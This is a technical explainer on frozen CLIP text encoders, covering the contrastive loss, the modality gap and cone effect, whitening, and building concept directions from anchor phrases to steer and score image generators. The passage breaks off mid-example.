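# Frozen CLIP text encoders as a shared space for steering and scoring multimodal models

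## What a frozen CLIP text encoder is

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns text into a vector of the same length. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the text is the picture's caption. Images and text therefore share one space, where the similarity between an image and a sentence is a single number.

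Several image generators pass their prompts through CLIP's text encoder. Researchers also use it to measure concepts. They encode a few phrases that exemplify a concept such as "safe" and a few for its opposite, then take the line between the two groups of vectors as a direction for the concept. They can then steer a generator along that direction, or rank images and prompts by how far along it they lie. The rankings stay comparable over time only if the encoder's weights don't change. An encoder whose weights are kept fixed during use is called frozen.

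### Training on pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate. Their first network, which predicted captions word by word, learned to recognise the object categories of ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Training the baseline to match images with their texts instead made it a further four times as efficient, and they kept this method.

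Matching works on a batch of $N$ pairs. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of image $i$ and $v_j$ the embedding of caption $j$, both scaled to length one. Their inner product $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine similarity: 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 at a right angle, -1 if they are opposite. The batch has $N^2$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are real, and training lowers

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

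The first fraction is the probability of matching image $i$ to its own caption among all captions in the batch. The second is the probability of matching caption $i$ to its own image among all images in the batch. The loss averages over both, so it is symmetric between images and captions. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect these probabilities.

Here is an invented batch of three pairs, with the cosine similarities filled in:

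| | "a dog on grass" | "a cat on a sofa" | "a red bus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| cat photo | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| bus photo | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.26 |

Radford and colleagues started training at $\tau = 0.07$. Dividing the cat photo's row by 0.07 gives 3.14, 4.00 and 1.71. Their exponentials are about 23.2, 54.6 and 5.6, so the right caption gets a probability of 54.6 out of 83.3, or 66%, and the cat photo's loss is $-\log 0.66$, or 0.42. The dog and bus photos have losses of 0.26 and 0.25. The same calculation on the columns gives 0.32, 0.37 and 0.21 for the three captions. The average of all six is about 0.31, compared with 1.10 for giving all three options equal probability. To lower the loss further, training has to raise the diagonal entries relative to the others. The entry that adds most to the loss is the 0.22 between the cat photo and the dog caption.

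Lowering the temperature to 0.01 with the same cosines raises the cat photo's probability for its own caption from 66% to 99.8% and reduces the loss to about 0.0005. Training adjusts the temperature along with the weights. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100 to prevent unstable training. They also used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions rather than the two in this example.

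Adding the same amount to every cosine in the table would not change the loss, which depends only on differences within a row or column. A cosine of 0.30 therefore means little without the cosines of other texts for the same image, and it can't be read as a "30% match". Even a small difference can give one text nearly all the probability. In the example that accompanies the code of OpenAI's *CLIP*, the released model compares one picture with the texts "a diagram", "a dog" and "a cat" and gives them probabilities of 99.3%, 0.4% and 0.3%. The code multiplies cosines by 100 before it computes probabilities, so the cosine for "a diagram" is only about 0.055 higher than the cosine for "a dog".

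### One prompt through the text encoder

The tokenizer lower-cases the prompt and splits it into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. It then adds one marker at the start and one at the end. The prompt "a photo of a cat" takes up seven positions, because its five common words become one token each and the markers add two. The *CLIP* page from Hugging Face, which hosts models and maintains widely used software for running them, documents a version with a vocabulary of 49,408 entries and a maximum of 77 positions. The original paper gives a vocabulary of 49,152 and a maximum of 76 positions.

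Each token becomes a vector, with 512 entries in the base model, and a 12-layer transformer updates the seven vectors together. At every layer, a position can draw information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "photo" contains nothing about the cat. Among the prompt's own positions, only the end marker comes late enough to gather information from the whole text (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023, *ReFACT*), so CLIP takes its summary from there.

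The remaining steps concern the end marker's vector only. The encoder normalizes it, multiplies it by a learned matrix $W$ (the projection into the shared space), and training scales the result to length one:

$$v = \frac{W h_{\text{end}}}{\lVert W h_{\text{end}} \rVert}.$$

This $v$ is the pooled embedding, the only text vector that the training loss compares with images. The seven vectors that come out of the transformer before the projection are the token states. Hugging Face's names are confusing because "pooled output" refers to the end marker's state before the projection, while $v$ is called "text embeddings".

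Stable Diffusion, the open image generator that first made CLIP's text encoder a standard part, uses the encoder's token states instead of the pooled embedding. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the "non-pooled output" of a fixed CLIP ViT-L/14 text encoder goes into the image network through cross-attention, which gives each region of the image its own weighted average of the token states. (ViT-L/14 is the name of the image encoder that OpenAI trained alongside this text encoder.) The text encoder is small, with about 123 million parameters and token states of 768 entries, according to ferrotorch's *sd-v1-5-clip-text-encoder* page.

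A direction found among pooled embeddings does not automatically apply to the states that Stable Diffusion uses. Part of the problem is that the two have different coordinates. If $d$ is a direction in the shared space, then $d \cdot W h = (W^{\top} d) \cdot h$, so we can use $W^{\top} d$ to measure the end marker's state. This solves the problem only for the end marker. The last-layer states at other tokens, such as "photo" or "cat", come from the same weights, but CLIP's loss has no term for them, so training never directly aligned them with images. The generator learned how to use them during its own training. The states at early tokens also contain no information about later words, so a shift that suits the end marker may be wrong for them.

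SDXL (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Stable Diffusion, is further removed from CLIP's shared space. It takes token states from the second-to-last layer of two text encoders, OpenAI's ViT-L and the larger ViT-bigG from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. It joins their vectors of 768 and 1,280 entries end to end into vectors of 2,048, so a direction from either encoder alone has the wrong length. SDXL also gives its image network one pooled embedding from the OpenCLIP encoder.

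### What freezing buys

Freezing the encoder saves work. Adding a new concept takes a few phrases and a few passes through a small network, with no labelled data or training run, and the resulting vectors can be saved and reused indefinitely.

Freezing the encoder has a larger benefit when another model is being trained. If a frozen encoder scores a generator's images after 1,000 training steps and again after 50,000, any change in the score for a given prompt comes from the images. If the encoder were also being trained, the score could rise because the encoder had changed. Freezing also helps when the embedding is an input to the model being trained. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) kept CLIP frozen while they trained two networks: a prior that produces a CLIP image embedding from a caption, and a decoder that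 produces an image from that embedding. Each image's embedding stayed the same throughout training, so the decoder could learn what kind of image each embedding represents.

CLIP's text and image embeddings share a space but are not fully interchangeable. Ramesh and colleagues skipped the prior and gave their decoder a text embedding in place of an image embedding. The resulting FID (a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better) was 16.55, compared with 7.99 for the full system and 9.16 for a separate decoder trained on text embeddings from the start. The images were still reasonable, so the substitution partly works. A likely reason for the worse score is that CLIP places texts and images in separate regions of the space (the modality gap), and the decoder had trained only on image embeddings.

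Arad and colleagues provide an example of a text encoder that is not frozen. They edited one layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder so that "The President of the United States" is encoded near "Joe Biden" and away from "Donald Trump". The edit changed 0.24% of the model's parameters, and the generator now draws a different person for that phrase. Anyone who had computed a direction from phrases about presidents before the edit would have to recompute it. Arad and colleagues took the target of the edit from an unedited copy of the encoder and judged the resulting images with another unedited CLIP model.

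A frozen encoder is one whose weights stay fixed while it is in use, though it may have been fine-tuned beforehand. HPSv2, which scores generated images by how well people would like them, is a CLIP model fine-tuned on human choices between images. Its weights stay fixed when it serves as a reward for training a generator, but its space is no longer that of the original CLIP model. Two frozen CLIP models from separate training runs don't share a space either. Their axes are unrelated, so a direction from one is meaningless in the other, even if their vectors have the same number of dimensions.

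### Where the encoder still sits in 2026

Makers of closed image generators rarely publish which text encoder they use, so the discussion below covers models with open weights. The table lists what each generator takes from its text encoders. The first three rows are based on Podell and colleagues, and the last two on Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for the standard library for running such models.

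| Generator | Source of the token states | Source of the single summary vector |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 | CLIP ViT-L | none |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | OpenCLIP ViT-H | none |
| SDXL | CLIP ViT-L and OpenCLIP ViT-bigG | OpenCLIP ViT-bigG |
| FLUX.1 | T5-XXL | CLIP ViT-L |
| FLUX.2 | Mistral 3 | none |

CLIP is being phased out as a prompt encoder in Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 and FLUX.2. FLUX.1 encodes the wording of the prompt with T5, a language model that was never trained on images, and uses CLIP only to produce one vector per prompt. The code of QEfficient, a library for running models on Qualcomm's chips, describes the same split. The FLUX.1 documentation lists the version of CLIP without a projection, so this vector is the end marker's state rather than the pooled embedding proper. For FLUX.2, Hugging Face lists a Mistral language model as the only text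 encoder, with no pooled input. A direction from CLIP can still score FLUX.2's pictures, but it can't steer them through the prompt.

The motive for the change was CLIP's weakness at composition. Stable Diffusion's developers report in their model card that it does badly on prompts such as "a red cube on top of a blue sphere", and Ramesh and colleagues say that CLIP fails to capture which attributes belong to which objects. *A Novel Sampling Scheme for Text- and Image-Conditional Image Synthesis* (Rampas, Pernias and Aubreville, 2023) credits T5-based generators with more precise composition, style and layout.

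Researchers still use older generators, though. *Diff-Instruct with Diffused Reward* (2026), a May paper on training one-step generators, uses SDXL with both its CLIP encoders as the reference model. Lu (2026) still puts CLIP first among the building blocks in a textbook chapter on image and video generators.

Scoring methods have kept using CLIP more consistently because they need what the contrastive loss trains it to produce, a single vector for a text that can be compared with a single vector for an image. HPSv2 and similar reward models build on CLIP, and the 2026 version of pyiqa, a toolbox for measuring image quality, includes both CLIP encoders. Outside scoring, the Ultralytics object-detection library includes OpenAI's text encoder to turn words into vectors aligned with image features. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, offers the text encoder with its projection.

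Many chat models that accept pictures use CLIP's image encoder but not its text encoder, so a mention of "CLIP" in a model's description doesn't mean that both are present. LLaVA, an influential open model from 2023, runs a picture through CLIP's image encoder, converts the resulting patch features with a small trained network, and feeds them to a language model that has its own way of representing words. Getting a CLIP text direction for LLaVA therefore requires loading the text encoder separately. That direction would be in CLIP's shared space, while LLaVA takes its image features from an earlier point in the encoder, before they are mapped into that space.

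## The shape of the embedding space

CLIP scales every embedding to length one, so each text and each image is a point on a sphere, in 512 dimensions for the base model and 768 for ViT-L/14. Texts cluster in one region of the sphere and images in another. This clustering is called the cone effect, and the separation between the two regions is called the modality gap. Both affect how to interpret a cosine similarity.

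### Measuring the cone and the gap

The usual measure of the cone effect is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings in a large sample. If embeddings covered a 512-dimensional sphere evenly, the average would be about 0 and nearly every cosine would fall between -0.13 and 0.13. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 everyday photographs, each with a human-written caption, from the MS-COCO dataset. The average cosine was 0.51 for CLIP's text encoder and 0.47 for its image encoder. The lowest cosine between any two captions was 0.01, so all the caption embeddings were less than 90 degrees apart.

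Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, used the length of the mean embedding instead, which they call $R$. The two measures are nearly the same, because

$$R^2 = \left\lVert \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} v_i \right\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} v_i \cdot v_j ,$$

which is the average cosine over all pairs, with each vector also paired with itself. An average cosine of 0.51 therefore means that the mean text embedding has length 0.71. A typical text then lies about 45 degrees from the direction of the mean. The cone is narrow only in the sense that it covers a minute share of a 512-dimensional sphere, and it leaves plenty of room for texts to differ.

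Its width also depends on the encoder's input. The table gives some of Restrepo and colleagues' values of $R$ for a frozen CLIP ViT-B/32, with their squares.

| Dataset | Texts: $R$ | Texts: $R^2$ | Images: $R$ | Images: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakeddit (news posts) | 0.745 | 0.56 | 0.654 | 0.43 |
| Recipes5k (dishes and ingredients) | 0.775 | 0.60 | 0.810 | 0.66 |
| COCO-QA (questions about photographs) | 0.852 | 0.73 | 0.691 | 0.48 |
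| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays and reports) | 0.915 | 0.84 | 0.970 | 0.94 |
| mBRSET (retina photographs and patient data) | 0.990 | 0.98 | 0.986 | 0.97 |

The COCO-QA images have almost the same average cosine similarity as Liang and colleagues' COCO images, but the questions are much closer together than the captions were (0.73 against 0.51), probably because questions resemble one another in form. CLIP's mean text embedding therefore depends on the sample, and phrases written to one template will have a longer mean embedding than captions in general.

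Liang and colleagues measured the modality gap as the distance between the mean image embedding $m_I$ and the mean text embedding $m_T$, and found a gap of 0.82 for CLIP. Combined with the averages of 0.47 and 0.51, this implies that a random image and a random caption have a cosine of only about 0.15. Two unrelated captions are therefore much closer to each other than a caption is to an unrelated image.

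A second measure, linear separability, is how often a linear classifier correctly labels embeddings it was not trained on as image or text. 50% means that the two sets overlap, and 100% means that a flat boundary separates them completely. The two measures can give different results because two thin clouds of points can have nearly the same centre and still be perfectly separable.

### Why images and texts separate

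Liang and colleagues gave a three-part explanation. First, deep networks produce cones even before training. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, the average cosine between two images was 0.99, and the effect persisted with random noise as input. Stacks of linear layers showed little of this effect, but two layers with a sigmoid nonlinearity reached 0.99. Liang and colleagues also proved that a random layer followed by a ReLU (which sets negative values to zero) raises the cosine between two inputs with high probability, unless the inputs are already nearly parallel.

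Second, each random initialisation produces a different cone. One architecture, initialised 25 times and fed the same data each time, produced 25 distinct clusters. CLIP's two encoders start from different random weights, so their embeddings start apart.

Third, the contrastive loss keeps CLIP's image and text embeddings apart. Liang and colleagues moved the two sets of embeddings towards each other, rescaled them to length one and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's final temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82. At higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. This test is weaker than it looks, because most changes to a trained model will raise the loss it was trained to minimise. Their fine-tuning runs are better evidence. Across six temperatures from 0.01 to 1, a higher temperature always left a smaller gap.

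They also trained small CLIP models from scratch on COCO. With ordinary initialisation, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, the gap started at 0.04 and grew to 0.75. Initialisation therefore affects the size of the gap, but training produces a gap even when the embeddings start out closely aligned.

Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed every suspected cause except the loss. They replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder, aligned the two encoders' outputs at the start, and trained on 2,048 pairs, each containing the same image twice. After 1,200 epochs the loss had fallen from 4.83 to 0.00, and linear separability had risen from 50% to 100%. They concluded that the loss itself creates the separation, which they renamed the "contrastive gap". They think the underlying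 problem is that embeddings fill too little of the sphere, because CLIP's loss pushes images away from wrong texts but not from other images.

However, the distance between the two centres in that experiment grew only from 0.00 to 0.06. Even if 0.06 is a squared distance, as the formula suggests, its square root is still far below CLIP's 0.82. The experiment shows that contrastive training can make two sets of embeddings separable, but it doesn't explain the size of CLIP's gap.

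Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap's size mainly to an information imbalance, meaning that a picture contains far more than its caption mentions. They tested this on images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Every caption named the digit, and the researchers varied how many of the other attributes it mentioned without changing the images. The gap shrank as captions became more complete. With full captions, training closed even a large initial gap, which the cone explanation does not predict. The result also held on real data. Of three CLIP models trained on CC12M, a set of web images with captions, the two trained on half or a quarter of each caption ended up with larger gaps than the one trained on full captions.

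Schrodi and colleagues propose that the modality gap arises because the image encoder has no information about which details a caption will mention. This limits how close matching pairs can get, so training lowers the loss by pushing images away from wrong texts instead. They also connect the gap to uncertainty. They fine-tuned a model trained on full captions using quarter captions, which make matching less certain. The gap grew more when they froze the temperature than when they let it adapt. This may be because a larger gap has a similar effect to a higher temperature. Embeddings have length one, so a larger component for modality leaves a smaller one for content, which shrinks the differences between cosines and makes the probabilities less extreme.

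The two later experiments seem to conflict because Fahim and colleagues used identical images, which leave no imbalance, and the two sets were still perfectly separable. The imbalance account doesn't explain that separability, but it does predict that the centres would stay close together, as they did. On current evidence, the loss is enough to make the two sets separable, and incomplete captions push their centres far apart.

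Embeddings also vary more with the objects in a picture than with their attributes, which Schrodi and colleagues trace to the same imbalance. The bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention something that is visible. Word frequency doesn't explain it, because attributes occur more often than objects in the captions of LAION-2B, a large training set. When they trained five models on the digit images, each with captions that always included a different factor, every model became biased towards the factor its captions always included. A visible property that captions seldom mention may therefore have little effect on CLIP's embeddings.

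### Two off-centre shells

CLIP's encoders produce vectors of varying length, and scaling them to length one discards part of their structure. Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, studied the vectors before this step, using the COCO validation set and CLIP ViT-B/32. They found that the image vectors form one hollow ellipsoid and the text vectors form another. After they subtracted the mean, the image vectors had lengths averaging 7.59, with a variance of only 0.19, so almost none lay near the centre. The shells are ellipsoids rather than spheres because some coordinates vary much more than others, and they are tilted because the coordinates are correlated.

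Neither shell is centred on the origin. The mean vector is 0.94 times as long as the vector of standard deviations for images, and 1.03 times as long for texts. The average squared length of a vector is the squared length of the mean plus the total variance, so the mean accounts for $0.94^2/(1+0.94^2)$, or 47%, of the images' squared length and 51% of the texts'. These shares match the average cosines that Liang and colleagues reported. Scaling the vectors in an off-centre shell to length one produces the cone.

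A few coordinates account for most of the offset. Levi and Gilboa separated images from texts with 100% accuracy using two of the 512 coordinates, and Schrodi and colleagues also found that two were enough. This concentration depends on the choice of axes, since a rotation or reflection could spread the offset over many coordinates without changing any cosine.

Levi and Gilboa argue that the offset arises because many "wrong" captions in a training batch are acceptable. A photo of a man on a beach fits dozens of captions, and the loss penalizes the model for confidently choosing among them. An embedding close to the mean is moderately similar to everything, so the model spreads probability across the captions. Common scenes should therefore lie nearer the mean than unusual ones. To test this, they defined an embedding's conformity as its average cosine with all the others, and found that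 it correlates at 0.9998 with the embedding's cosine to the mean. This correlation follows almost directly from the definition, because for vectors of length one the average of $v \cdot v_k$ over all $k$ is the inner product of $v$ with the mean. The example images are more informative, since those with high conformity show scenes that could be anywhere, while those with low conformity show distinctive people or objects.

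In Levi and Gilboa's account, the modality gap exists because a common picture can have an unusual caption, or the reverse. If an image and its caption had to sit at the same point, that point could not be close to the mean for one and far from it for the other. Levi and Gilboa moved the image shell towards and away from the origin and found that the conformity distributions of images and texts matched best near the trained position. This is consistent with their explanation, but they did not test the cause directly by training models with more or fewer acceptable wrong captions.

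### Whitening and the mixture on the sphere

Mean-centering subtracts the average embedding of a large sample. Whitening goes further and also evens out the spread:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}(v - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the sample's mean and $\Sigma$ its covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how coordinates vary together. The coordinates of $w$ have mean zero, variance one and no correlation. Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, introduced this map for CLIP. They found that whitened embeddings are close to a standard normal distribution, so that the squared length of $w$ gives an estimate of how likely an image or caption is:

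$$\log p(w) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

A long whitened vector indicates an unusual input. Betser and colleagues supported the normal approximation with statistical tests and used the score to find artifacts in generated images and to measure the complexity of texts. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution*, a 2026 conference paper that Gilboa lists among his group's work, reports more generally that features learned with this family of losses follow an almost exact normal distribution in synthetic settings and in pretrained models.

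Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, object that a single normal distribution has a single centre, so that any rare subject looks abnormal. They whiten images and texts separately, scale the results to length one, and fit a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions, the counterpart on a sphere of round normal clusters:

$$p(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \, C_d(\kappa_k)\, e^{\kappa_k \mu_k \cdot u}.$$

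Each component $k$ has a central direction $\mu_k$, a weight $\pi_k$ and a concentration $\kappa_k$, and $C_d$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Fitting alternates between calculating the probability that each embedding belongs to each component and updating the components. The update moves each centre to the direction of its members' weighted average and sets the concentration from the length of that average, which is $R$ for a single cluster. With 500 components, typical clusters had keywords such as "apples, fruit, food" or "clock, tower, building".

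Yu and colleagues compared their mixture model with Whitened CLIP on COCO captions about common and rare subjects. When a common and a rare caption were paired at random, Whitened CLIP gave the common one the higher likelihood 78% of the time and the mixture 58%, where 50% would mean no bias against rare subjects. In a second test, each method had to tell COCO images from unrelated ones while accepting 95% of the COCO images. Whitened CLIP wrongly accepted 68% of the unrelated images and the mixture 48%. However, they fitted the mixture on the same COCO validation split that they used for the first test, and with 500 components and about 5,000 samples, some centres may coincide with test captions.

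The normal and mixture descriptions conflict less than they appear to. Each coordinate can look normally distributed even when the points form clusters in the full space, because a coordinate mixes contributions from many clusters. The normal model is adequate for roughly measuring how unusual an input is, but the mixture is better for identifying which kind of thing the input resembles.

### Whether closing the gap helps

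The answer depends on how one closes it. *TEVI* (Mahajan, Rao and colleagues, 2026) is the newest method in the table below. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a vector from a few active features, to break an image embedding into parts, and keeps only the parts relevant to a given caption.

| Work | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Shifted frozen embeddings, best shift per dataset | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 90.1% to 90.8% with a wider gap, and on EuroSAT from 54.1% to 56.5% with a narrower one |
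| Schrodi and colleagues | Set the coordinates that differ most between images and texts to zero | Gap closed; performance fell sharply, then partly recovered |
| Fahim and colleagues | Fine-tuned CLIP with added terms that spread embeddings out and pull pairs together | ImageNet accuracy rose from 13% to 14–15%; retrieval was level or slightly worse |
| Restrepo and colleagues | Shifted frozen embeddings, then trained a linear classifier on image and text together | Partial closing helped; full closing sometimes cost a little |
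| Mahajan and colleagues | Edited each image embedding according to a caption | Matching pairs moved closer together and retrieval improved |

Across 98 CLIP-like models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with a larger modality gap performed slightly better, but they were also larger and trained on more data. After controlling for such factors, models with a larger gap performed worse. Comparing existing models therefore doesn't settle how the gap affects performance.

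Shifting frozen embeddings does less than one might expect. Let $\Delta = m_I - m_T$. Moving an image $x$ to $x - \lambda\Delta$ and a text $t$ to $t + \lambda\Delta$ changes their inner product to

$$x \cdot t + \lambda\, x \cdot \Delta - \lambda\, t \cdot \Delta - \lambda^2 \lVert \Delta \rVert^2 .$$

The shift adds three terms to the original $x \cdot t$. When CLIP chooses among several class names for an image, only one of these terms, $-\lambda\, t \cdot \Delta$, differs between the names (apart from the effect of rescaling to length one). The shift therefore favours the same names for every image, rather than bringing each image closer to its own description. This may be why the best direction varied between datasets. In another of Liang and colleagues' tests, widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced how often CLIP gave photos of faces a crime-related or non-human label. The rate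 fell from 15.7% to 13.7% for white faces, and by less for the other groups.

Similar caution applies to the gains Restrepo and colleagues report. A linear classifier with a bias term can absorb any constant shift, so the gains must come from the rescaling or from easier training, and they are not evidence that images and texts agree better in content.

Methods that change more than a constant have better results, but they also change the space in which embeddings are compared. Fahim and colleagues retrained the encoders and replaced the final projection with a smaller one, which is why their ImageNet accuracies are so low. Mahajan and colleagues kept the image encoder frozen but fine-tuned the text encoder. Either approach would require recomputing any direction computed with the original text encoder.

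### Comparing embeddings that share a mean

A user of frozen CLIP can leave the gap open and correct the comparison instead. Write each text embedding as the mean plus a remainder, $t_i = m_T + r_i$. Then

$$t_i \cdot t_j = \lVert m_T \rVert^2 + m_T \cdot r_i + m_T \cdot r_j + r_i \cdot r_j .$$

Only the last term compares what is particular to the two texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mean has squared length 0.6 and every text has inner product 0.6 with it. The two middle terms are then zero, and each remainder has squared length $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. If two texts have a raw cosine of 0.7, the inner product of their remainders is $0.7 - 0.6 = 0.1$, and the cosine between the remainders is $0.1/0.4 = 0.25$. If the raw cosine is 0.5, the inner product is -0.1 and the cosine is -0.25, so two pairs that both look fairly similar by raw cosine can have remainder cosines of opposite sign.

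In this example, centering changes the scale but not the order. The order can change when texts differ in their inner product with the mean. For instance, a query might have an inner product of 0.6 with the mean, while candidates A and B have 0.7 and 0.5. If the query's raw cosine is 0.66 with A and 0.62 with B, A ranks first. After centering, the inner products are $0.66 - 0.6 - 0.7 + 0.6 = -0.04$ for A and $0.62 - 0.6 - 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.12$ for B, so B ranks first. A came first before centering only because it is similar to texts in general, which Levi and Gilboa call high conformity.

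Subtracting one text embedding from another makes centering unnecessary:

$$t_A - t_B = (m_T + r_A) - (m_T + r_B) = r_A - r_B .$$

The text mean cancels exactly, regardless of its length or the sample it came from. It also cancels in a difference of means, because each anchor set's mean contains $m_T$ once, however many anchors the set has. Scaling the two set means to length one before subtracting leaves some of $m_T$ in the difference. If their original lengths were 0.9 and 0.8, the remainder would be $(1/0.9 - 1/0.8)\,m_T$, or about $-0.14\,m_T$.

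Now scale $t_A - t_B$ to length one, call it $d$, and use it to score images. With $x = m_I + s$, where $s$ is the image's remainder,

$$x \cdot d = m_I \cdot d + s \cdot d .$$

The first term is the same for every image, so it affects thresholds but not rankings. Suppose $d$ points from "unsafe" to "safe", $m_I \cdot d$ is 0.05, and three images have $s \cdot d$ equal to 0.03, -0.01 and -0.04. Their scores are 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. A cut-off at zero passes all three, including two that lie on the unsafe side of the average image. Subtracting $m_I \cdot d$, estimated from a large sample of images, puts zero at the average image. The right cut-off for a task may still be elsewhere, and unequal anchor sets can also move it.

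Scoring images against a single text lacks this protection. The inner product $x \cdot t$ contains the term $s \cdot m_T$, which measures how close an image is to texts in general. This term varies between images, so it can change their ranking. Whitening images and texts separately may weaken their alignment, because CLIP was trained to align $x$ with $t$ and whitening applies a different matrix to each.

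Cancellation removes the means, but it doesn't make what remains of the text and image embeddings agree. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each class in several image datasets and listed each class's nearest neighbours, once using images and once using texts. They then measured the share of class pairs that the two lists put in opposite order, which would average 0.5 for unrelated lists. For CLIP the share was 0.34 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and about 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and on three 100-class subsets of ImageNet. CLIP can still classify images well, because that only requires the right text to be closer to an image than the wrong ones. Using a text direction requires more, because the line from "unsafe" to "safe" among texts must also order the images.

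## What it means for a concept to be a direction

A concept direction is a unit vector $d$ along which embeddings are supposed to change as a concept becomes more present. Most people build one from anchors, which are phrases that exemplify the concept or its opposite. For "safe", the anchors might include "a child wearing a bicycle helmet" on one side and "a child playing with matches" on the other. Let $p_1,\dots,p_n$ be the embeddings of the anchors for the concept and $q_1,\dots,q_m$ those for its opposite. The difference of means is

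$$d = \frac{\bar p - \bar q}{\lVert \bar p - \bar q \rVert}, \qquad \bar p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i, \qquad \bar q = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j q_j .$$

We score an embedding $v$ against a concept's direction $d$ by computing $v \cdot d$, and steer it by adding a multiple of $d$. Both uses assume that adding the concept to a text shifts its embedding in about the same way whatever else the text describes, and that the same shift separates images with the concept from images without it.

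### Locations, boundaries and subspaces

The mean of the concept's anchors, $\bar p$, is a location, and comparing images with it can give a different ranking from comparing them with the direction $d$. Suppose every anchor for "safe" and "unsafe" describes a kitchen. After mean-centering, let the first coordinate stand for kitchens and the second for safety, with invented values. The safe anchors average (0.6, 0.3) and the unsafe ones (0.6, -0.3). An image of a dangerous kitchen is at (0.7, -0.2) and an image of a safe beach is at (-0.5, 0.4). The inner product with the safe anchors' mean is 0.36 for the dangerous kitchen and -0.18 for the safe beach, so the dangerous kitchen scores higher because it shows a kitchen. Subtracting the unsafe mean from the safe mean removes the kitchen coordinate, and normalizing the result gives $d = (0, 1)$. The inner product with $d$ is -0.2 for the dangerous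 kitchen and 0.4 for the safe beach.

A linear classifier trained on the same anchors produces a boundary, the set of points where $w \cdot v = b$. The vector $w$ is also a direction, but it is fitted to separate the anchors rather than to describe how they differ. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, uses $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\bar p - \bar q)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups. If the concept moves two coordinates by 1 each, but the second has four times the variance, $w$ is proportional to (1, 0.25). This may rank new texts better because it relies less on the noisy coordinate, but a shift along $w$ changes the two coordinates in the wrong proportion. Separating the anchors also proves little when there are few of them, because in 768 dimensions a flat boundary can almost always separate twenty embeddings perfectly, however they are labeled.

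Some concepts need a subspace, which consists of several directions and all their combinations. The differences between five colours can span up to four dimensions, but a single direction can only contrast one group of colours with another. "Unsafe" may also need several directions, because the shift from a safe kitchen to a burning one need not be parallel to the shift from a quiet street to one with speeding cars. The difference of means averages these shifts into one direction.

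### Ideal words

Any change to a prompt shifts its embedding at least slightly, so the test is whether the size of the shift reflects the change in meaning. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of opening a prompt, "a photo of a" and "a picture of a", each followed by "place", "object" or "person". In the trained CLIP text encoder, switching the opening moved the embedding much less than switching the noun. This was not true in an untrained encoder. The encoder therefore learned during training to represent "photo" and "picture" as having nearly the same meaning. The comparison covers only six prompts, but the result would be expected from a loss that compares texts with images.

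Whether a shift stays the same across contexts is a harder question. Trager and colleagues tested it by arranging prompts in a grid of attributes and objects and approximating each embedding as a sum:

$$t_{a,o} \approx u_0 + u_a + u_o .$$

Here $u_0$ is the average of all embeddings in the grid. The vector $u_a$ is the average embedding of the prompts with attribute $a$, minus $u_0$, and $u_o$ is the same for object $o$. Trager and colleagues call $u_a$ and $u_o$ ideal words. Each depends on the other entries in the grid, so ideal words are not the embeddings of actual words. Among all approximations of this additive form, ideal words give the smallest total squared error.

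A two-by-two grid shows how this works and where it fails. The vectors below have invented coordinates and are not scaled to length one. The first coordinate separates cars from houses, the second separates red from green, and the third stands for greenhouses.

| | car | house |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1, 0) | (-1, 1, 0) |
| green | (1, -1, 0) | (-1, 0, 0.8) |

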